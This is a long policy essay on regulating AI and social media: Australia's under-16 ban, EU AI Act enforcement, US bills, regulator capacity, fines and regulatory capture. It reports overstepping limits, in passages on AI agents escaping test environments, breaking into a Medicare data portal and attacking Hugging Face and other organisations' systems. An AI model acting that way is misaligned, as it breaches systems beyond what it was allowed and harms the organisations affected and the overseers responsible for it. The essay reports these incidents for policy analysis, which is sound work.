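The country's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports these changes:

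| Children aged 10 to 15, or their parents | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child thinks those without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parent does not know that the child used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

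Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. The survey has no comparison group, because the law applied to the whole country at once, and three months is a short time. The same regulator had earlier reported a more favourable result, a fall in the share of under-16s with accounts from 49.7 to 31.3 percent, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). Independent researchers who followed 408 adolescents found that more than 85 percent of under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

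The companies limited the law's effect more than children getting round it did. Of the children who still had an account, 50.2 percent said this was because the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 percent said it was because the platform had guessed their age wrongly. But 37.1 percent had got round the law by giving their age as 16 or over.

Even so, fewer children thought that people without social media were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to go along with others. These pressures, which keep users in the trap Bursztyn and colleagues describe, eased while most children were still online. A poorly enforced law can therefore help a moral movement by changing what people think everyone else does. But more parents lost track of what their children were doing, which could make persuasion at home harder.

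By March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The maximum fine is A$49.5 million (about US$34.8 million), which Meta takes in roughly every hour and a half. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the government proposed doubling the fine and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. Australia had started with a widely shared moral aim and a clear rule, and within seven months its government was asking for more regulatory capacity.

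### Barring minors from AI companions

Some American lawmakers want a stricter limit for AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or therapist. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. Every chatbot user would have to prove their age with more than a typed birth date, and chatbots would have to remind users regularly that they are not human. A company could face a fine of up to $100,000 for knowingly offering minors a chatbot that drew them into sexual conversation or encouraged suicide.

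A ban of this kind would affect a common habit. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Nearly a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends.

Researchers know much less about the effects of chatbots. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least briefly. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. We can't conclude much about children from either study.

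Individual restraint may work better for companion chatbots than for social media, because a teenager who gives up a chatbot does not lose touch with anyone at school. But friends and teachers are less likely to notice chatbot use, which makes praise and blame less effective. The GUARD Act would not rely on restraint, praise or blame, though an enforcer would have to decide when a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion.

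### Disputed harm, moral panic, speech and privacy

The case for a temperance movement is weaker if the harm is small. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their wellbeing. The historian David Sessions, whom Read quotes, says that researchers also dispute the "loneliness epidemic" and the link between phones and depression. These are good reasons to doubt that phones explain most teenage unhappiness. But the average effect can be small even if a few people are seriously harmed. People may also reasonably want to stop wasting their evenings, even if scrolling does not make them ill.

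Peter Suderman, an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, sees a familiar moral panic. In an essay for American Compass, he recalls that critics in the early 1800s thought novels controlled young women. In 1942 New York's mayor sent police to seize pinball machines. They took more than 2,000 on the first day, and the city's ban lasted until 1976. Suderman also cites a review of 61 early studies of internet addiction that found many of them flawed, and points out that people can simply log off.

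The pinball ban is a fair warning about how long a bad law can last, but earlier generations were right to worry about whiskey and cigarettes. The studies Suderman mentions date from 1996 to 2006, before most people had smartphones. The students who would pay to be rid of TikTok are the best answer to his point about logging off, because they could log off at any time but wanted to be paid to do it.

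Posts also differ from alcohol because they are speech. A commenter on Read's essay thought the closest precedent for a campaign against "slop" was the fascist censorship of "degenerate" art. This objection is strongest when officials decide which content is worthless. It is weak against Lindsey's boycotts and book clubs, since persuasion is itself speech, and against a school that collects every phone regardless of what is on it.

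Age limits fall in between. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011 but upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025. In Australia, a rights group and Reddit have asked the High Court to overturn the under-16 law. At the hearing in November, Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). One of the teenagers who originally joined the rights group's case told reporters that the government wanted to control what future voters see (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

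Age checks also create new stores of personal data, because a company has to check adults as well to identify which users are children. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled disputes about age. Australia's law requires companies to offer an alternative to government ID and to destroy the data after use. An outside service could also confirm that a user is over 16 without telling the platform who they are. Both safeguards depend on someone checking that the data has been deleted, which few users could do themselves.

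### Which AI harms users can avoid

Persuading users to show restraint can reduce a harm only if it depends on what those users do.

| Harm | What users can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse of feeds | Delete apps, set limits, make pacts with friends | Addictive design and the fear of missing out |
| Dependence on companions | Stop, or talk to people instead | Children whose parents do not know |
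| Cheap generated content | Ignore it and pay for human work | Fraud and fakes aimed at other people |
| Workplace monitoring | Very little | The employer chooses the software |
| Military use | Nothing | The armed forces choose the software |
| Job loss | Very little | Employers save money whether or not workers use AI at home |
| Loss of control | Nothing | Developers train and run the systems |

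Temperance could partly curb generated content because platforms respond to what people watch. If enough viewers skipped it, fewer people would make it. But a swindler who sends a million messages can profit from a handful of replies, so fraud would stay profitable even after a very successful campaign. For the last four harms in the table, the customer is usually an employer, a government or the developer itself, so a family that uses its phones less has no effect on those harms.

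### Boycotts and refusal to work

Besides changing users' habits, a moral movement can persuade customers to take their money elsewhere and employees to refuse certain work, and so put pressure on a company over harms that users cannot avoid. This is the best reply to the third step of the argument being tested.

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its supporters objected to OpenAI's work for the government and to a $25 million donation by its president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC supporting Trump. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, Bregman argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. He says quitting Facebook meant losing friends, photographs and community groups, whereas cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds and the alternatives are just as good. The experiment by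 Bursztyn and colleagues suggests he is right that ChatGPT is easier to quit, since a chatbot's users do not depend on one another.

More than 1.2 million people had joined the ChatGPT boycott, according to *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum. OpenAI reported about 50 million paying subscribers at the time. Even if everyone who joined had been a subscriber and cancelled, the company would have lost about 2.4 percent of its paying subscribers.

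The campaign grew after a dispute over military use. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government cut it off. OpenAI then signed an agreement to take its place. Within days Sam Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would add explicit limits on domestic surveillance. Employees and journalists had also criticised the deal, so the boycott was at most one cause of the change. Still, the company changed a contract in which ordinary users had no part. The dispute also shows the weakness of refusal, because the Pentagon could replace a supplier that refused, just as a subscriber could replace ChatGPT.

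Bregman's main historical example has a similar limit. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's buses for 381 days from December 1955, and he credits them with breaking segregated transport. Their boycott strengthened the cause and badly damaged the bus company's finances, but the city still refused to give way. The boycott ended when a Supreme Court ruling against bus segregation, which the city had to obey, took effect.

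Workers may have more power than customers, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of specialists. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. Those employees were defending Altman, but staff could use the same threat to demand safer practices.

Google's employees tried something close to this in 2018, after learning that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise, and that July it won one of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

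## What a regulator needs to hold an AI company to account

Google could drop its promise on weapons because its employees had no way to enforce it. A public body can hold a company to a rule, but only if it has enough regulatory capacity: authority, independence, money, expertise, information and remedies. In late 2026 the European Union had the strongest legal powers over frontier AI, but most of the companies that build it were in the United States, which still had no federal law on it.

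### The EU's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025 their developers have had to keep technical documents on each model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test and secure them, report serious incidents and reduce "systemic risks". These risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological incidents, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

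For the first year the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. That changed on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the models:

1. **Demanding information.** The office can require technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
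2. **Evaluating a model.** If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alarm, the office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
3. **Ordering changes.** The office can require a developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a company that withholds documents or access, although Christoph puts it at 1 percent. The Commission must show intent or negligence and let the company respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission is still in a much stronger position than the railroad commissioners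 of 1887, who had to ask a court to enforce their orders.

The European Commission says in its guidance for developers that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers if those fail. It waited three weeks before using them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Most large developers had already signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta had not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Christoph expects companies outside the code to get more requests.

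The act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or monitors workers, are not yet in force. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay leaves workers without the rules' protection, and a temperance movement would not help them either.

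### California, New York and federal preemption

California is one of two American states that have passed laws on frontier AI. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which officials would otherwise struggle to learn about. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

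New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state gave its officials the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

The Trump administration has kept trying to override state AI laws since the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on them in 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and told the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides them. The FTC did so in summer 2026. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that the agency claimed its ban on unfair and deceptive practices could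 override some state AI laws, while admitting that the statute does not mention preemption.

A policy statement does not bind judges, and the executive order mainly addressed laws that make a model change truthful answers. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it is probably safer from a federal challenge than a state law on biased outputs. But a state with a small legal budget may hesitate to enforce a law if it expects a federal lawsuit.

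### Three bills in Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

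| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval first | Commerce secretary can block a dangerous model |
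| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, limits on the pace of development |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would also be the first to deal with the pace of development. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and set how much human oversight the company must keep, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Under this law, AI developers would not need the antitrust waiver they requested in September.

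The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after the law passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once. If Congress passed the law in spring 2027, those measures would begin in autumn 2028, a few months before Trump leaves office.

The White House already does some of this without a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. A task force that Trump created in October has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These measures arrived faster than any law could, but the president can drop them on his own.

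Outside Congress, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Michael Toscano's Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and no override of state laws (ARI, 2026). Anthropic circulated a much weaker draft bill. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the leaked text arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. The legislation that Amodei outlined a month later, with embedded evaluators and speed limits, was closer to the SAFE AI Act.

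### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC already has some authority over American AI companies through consumer protection and antitrust law. Congress founded the agency in 1914 and allowed no more than three of its five commissioners to come from one party. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a limit the Supreme Court upheld in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without giving any of these reasons. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president.

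FTC commissioners now know that they can lose their jobs for suing a company the president likes. The limit on how many can come from one party offers little protection, because a president can leave the other party's seats empty. Branch notes that within days of the ruling, the agency published its statement on state AI laws, which closely followed the administration's AI agenda.

The FTC still challenges Big Tech in court. It has continued its cases against Meta and Amazon and brought the new suit over Amazon's advertising auctions. Supporters of presidential control can also argue that it is more democratic, because voters can punish a president for poor enforcement but don't elect commissioners. That argument is weaker for decisions about a single company, because few voters follow them.

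The ruling makes it doubtful that Congress could protect the head of a new AI agency from dismissal. The three bills do not depend on such protection, because they place the regulator in a department whose secretary the president can already dismiss. Presidential control is a particular concern for a licensing system, because an administration could delay a licence to punish a company or grant one too easily to a friendly company. The administration that would approve Anthropic's models had cut the company off over its refusal to allow military uses.

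Congress could protect a regulator in other ways. It could fund the agency through fees on developers, much as it gave meat inspection permanent funding in 1906, so that nobody could cut off its money in a yearly budget. It could make officials publish their reasons for approving or blocking a model. It could also let states and injured people sue when the agency does nothing. These measures would make interference slower and easier to see, though none would stop a determined president.

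The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which does not answer to any one national leader but also negotiates trade. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. Commissioners therefore have to consider the risk of tariffs on European exports when they decide whether to punish an American developer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising New York Times reporting, describes commissioners as undecided about tougher regulation because of the economic and geopolitical harm it could cause.

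### Money and expertise

The bodies that test or supervise AI models are very small compared with the companies they deal with. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and cannot compel companies to cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission is larger, but it also handles mergers, fraud, privacy and advertising across the whole economy.

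| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | About 1,300 in 2024, with 1,100 planned for 2026 | $426 million in 2024, with $384 million requested for 2026 |
| CAISI | – | Up to $10 million for 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £100 million at its start, then about £66 million a year |
| EU AI Office | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance | €46.5 million at its start |

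Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion, or $190 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as the FTC's annual budget in a little over two days and as much as the AI Office's initial funding in about seven hours.

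The comparison exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic spends much of its money on computing, while a regulator mostly needs people who understand frontier models and doesn't need to train one. METR, with a staff of about 30, has examined Anthropic's internal data in considerable depth, so a few dozen specialists can do useful work if a company gives them access.

But the AI Office has many companies to watch. If it divided its 38 safety staff among ten developers, each would get fewer than four people. Published counts of these staff vary slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, while an official reply cited in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, but whether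 it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, and it would let the office assign more specialists to each one. But smaller developers, including some that publish models for anyone to download, would get less supervision.

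Hiring may be harder than finding the money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the British institute escaped much of the civil service's bureaucracy when it was set up, and that at least two people left the EU office to join it. Every public body also competes with AI labs that can offer shares as well as high salaries. A government can partly avoid this problem by relying on outside evaluators, as the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would. But if developers choose and pay those evaluators, a strict evaluator risks losing customers.

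### Who gets to see the evidence

In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In November METR published results from one such arrangement. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research.

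The public could not check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. But METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently.

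Anthropic's reason for withholding a detailed account of how AI speeds up research is fair, since publishing it could make the race between laboratories worse. Withholding it also protects a commercial advantage, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered. A regulator could see the evidence without making it public and act on it, as the FDA can with drug companies' trade secrets. METR saw the evidence only because Anthropic invited it in, and it could not order the company to do anything.

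The same assessment shows why a second opinion is useful when a company both sets a safety threshold and decides when it has reached it. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

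Information can also arrive too late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For up to three months, officials could not check what the agent had reached or warn anyone affected.

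Existing reporting laws might not have shortened that delay. The deadline in California's SB 53 starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed one. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that enters a health database without hurting anyone would probably fall outside the definition. Even if a developer did report an incident, the report would go to a California state office that has no duty to tell the Australian government. Australia would need its own reporting rule, or an agreement with the countries where the developers are based.

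Employees can report information that a company leaves out. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them, and SB 53 protects those who warn of catastrophic danger. But a whistleblower can only prompt an investigation, and someone with technical knowledge and access to the company's records still has to work out whether the warning is right.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected fine for breaking it is larger than the gain. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it.

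Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €100 billion. The largest fine under the AI Act would be 3 percent of that, or €3 billion. Suppose too that it would save €500 million by cutting back on safety testing. If it has a 10 percent chance of paying the maximum fine, the expected cost is

0.10 × €3 billion = €300 million,

which is less than the €500 million it saves. If the chance rises to 20 percent, the expected cost is €600 million, and the company does better by obeying. The two sides balance at about 16.7 percent, or one chance in six.

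The probability that a company pays a fine depends on the regulator's capacity to notice the breach, prove it and win any appeal. If the chances of these are 50, 50 and 80 percent, the chance that the company pays is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 percent. If staff shortages halve the chance of noticing the breach, the chance of paying falls to 10 percent and the fine no longer deters. The EU could restore deterrence by doubling the maximum fine to 6 percent of turnover or by hiring enough people to notice twice as many breaches.

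The calculation leaves out several things that make a fine less effective. Regulators rarely impose the maximum. The Commission's 2025 fine on Apple under the Digital Markets Act was about 0.14 percent of its annual revenue, which for this developer would be €140 million. A fine of that size would not deter the developer even if it were certain to pay. Delay also reduces the effect of a fine. If the company could earn 10 percent a year on its money, a €3 billion fine due in five years would be worth about €1.86 billion today, and with a 20 percent chance of paying it, the expected cost would be about €370 million. The executive who cut the testing might also have left by then.

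The sum also leaves out consequences that make the law stronger than it appears from the sum alone. An order to withdraw a model could cost far more than a fine. If this developer earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe, losing that market would cost €20 billion a year. A public finding that a company lost control of its models could drive away customers and would help injured people sue.

The calculation also assumes that companies weigh each breach in advance. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI planned the attack on Hugging Face. In such a case, the gain is the time and money the company saves by using weaker precautions, and its managers may never have calculated it. A fine also comes after the harm, so for the most dangerous models, the power to stop a release matters more than the size of the fine.

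American fines are much further from the break-even point. The state laws set fines of $1 million to $3 million per violation, so prosecutors would have to prove a great many violations to offset a saving of hundreds of millions. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

### The Commission's first investigations

The AI Act now faces its first serious test. Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information.

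The cases concern agents that escaped from test environments in the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One item is whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

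The companies have a good legal argument because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers reach in such cases. The issue also affects Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

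People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The duty to assess systemic risks applies to the developer of a model on the EU market. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models involved as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, it would find it harder to use the exemption for testing before release. Timing is another difficulty, because both breaches took place before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August, although the duties already applied.

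Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. The Commission has started reasonably well by that standard, with formal requests after three weeks and possible investigations after four or five months. But Uuk says the German MEP Axel Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, complained in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he wanted.

Cases can also take years to finish. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, the Commission opened its first formal case in December 2023, against X, and fined the company €120 million two years later. At the same pace, a decision on OpenAI and Anthropic would come around the end of 2028. If EU judges then ruled that the exemption covers escapes during testing, the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the AI Act before the Commission could punish a company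 for the next escape.

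## Objections to putting regulatory capacity first

Even if the European Commission wins its first cases against AI developers, a stronger regulator may be the wrong goal. It could end up serving the companies, become a danger itself, or arrive too late to make a difference. Some critics would rather rely on unions and users, and others think a movement has to come before any regulator. All of them dispute the argument's last step, that neither a law nor a moral movement is enough without regulatory capacity.

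### Companies capture their regulators

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and then shapes it for its own benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can profit from those powers, especially by getting officials to keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new major carriers since 1938. In the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two and so competed with the trains.

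Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Stigler's example is the quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Spread over about 200 million people, that was $25 each. Hardly anyone would spend a day studying the quotas to save $25, but the oil companies had enough at stake to work hard to unseat a politician who opposed them. Stigler thought the public would reject the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but people instead elect representatives who also decide hundreds of other matters.

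Stigler also guessed that a more concentrated industry can spend more on getting favourable laws. The argument for putting regulatory capacity first starts from the premise that a few AI companies are powerful enough to block a law. If so, they may also be powerful enough to take over the body that enforces it. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act would be especially useful to them, because small developers might not be able to afford the tests.

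The economist Sam Peltzman argues in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) that industries usually fight new regulators. Companies resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the 1930s and the safety and environmental rules of the 1970s. Peltzman thinks Stigler's theory explains much better what happens afterwards, when companies learn to work with the new agency and its officials listen to them.

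Regulatory capture can also end. In 1971 Peltzman served on a government committee that wanted more competition in freight. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, told the committee to drop the idea because truckers and their union had frightened too many members of Congress. A few years later, as president, Ford demanded a bill within 18 months, and Congress soon passed everything the committee had wanted. Inflation and the cost of rescuing bankrupt railroads had made the old rules too expensive to keep.

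Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars diagnose capture far too readily. They would require a testable account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intended and helped cause this shift. One famous piece of evidence for capture is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney wrote that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it would come to take the railroads' view. Like much of the evidence Gabriel Kolko used, the letter shows what railroad men hoped for, but not what the Commission did.

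Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year and cost $4 billion to follow. If lobbyists weaken it so that it prevents only $7 billion, the capture is weak, because the public still gains $3 billion and would be worse off without the rule. If it prevents only $3 billion, the capture is strong, because the rule costs more than it saves and the public would do better with a different rule or none. Moss and Carpenter report in the same book's last chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, that credible evidence of strong capture is hard to find.

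That is partly a result of their method. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition exceptionally demanding and notes that they admit probably no case meets it without controversy. If almost no case can meet the definition, capture will look rare however common it is.

Their evidence on why some agencies are more independent is more useful. Federal health agencies that built their own scientific expertise have been much more independent of industry than the bureau that regulates gun dealers. Mine inspectors became tougher after well-publicised disasters. Agencies can also appoint people to argue against the prevailing view, and courts can overturn decisions based on little evidence.

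Moss and Carpenter add that companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they use it to shut out rivals. The campaign against federal inspection of payment apps was an attempt to weaken regulation. Abolishing the regulator can't be the solution in such cases, because that is what the companies want.

The risk of capture therefore weakens the case for putting regulatory capacity first but does not defeat it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues in the same book that officials who regulate a complicated industry may favour its companies without any corruption, simply because they depend on them for information. An AI regulator with its own experts and access to models would depend less on the companies. Licensing powers also need closer oversight than inspection powers, because licences can keep competitors out.

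### A strong regulator could become a danger

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use its power against an AI company. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the Northern District of California's order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February 2026 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every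 federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The second ruling is the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
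|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, two to one, 25 September |
| Measures at issue | Ban across government, contractor boycott, designation under a military procurement law | Exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain under a 2018 law |
| Security risk | Government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models | Claude's built-in limits had stopped it from doing tasks for government users |
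| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | No violation, because the reason was a refused contract term |

The rulings are partly compatible. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but that doesn't entitle it to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. However, the judges disagreed about why the government acted and gave different weight to Claude's refusals. The California court examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

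Both cases may continue. Axios expected the government to appeal in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington in October to rehear its case, warning that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

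Courts can be slow to protect a company. In April an appeals court let the Pentagon keep labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the case went on, although it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

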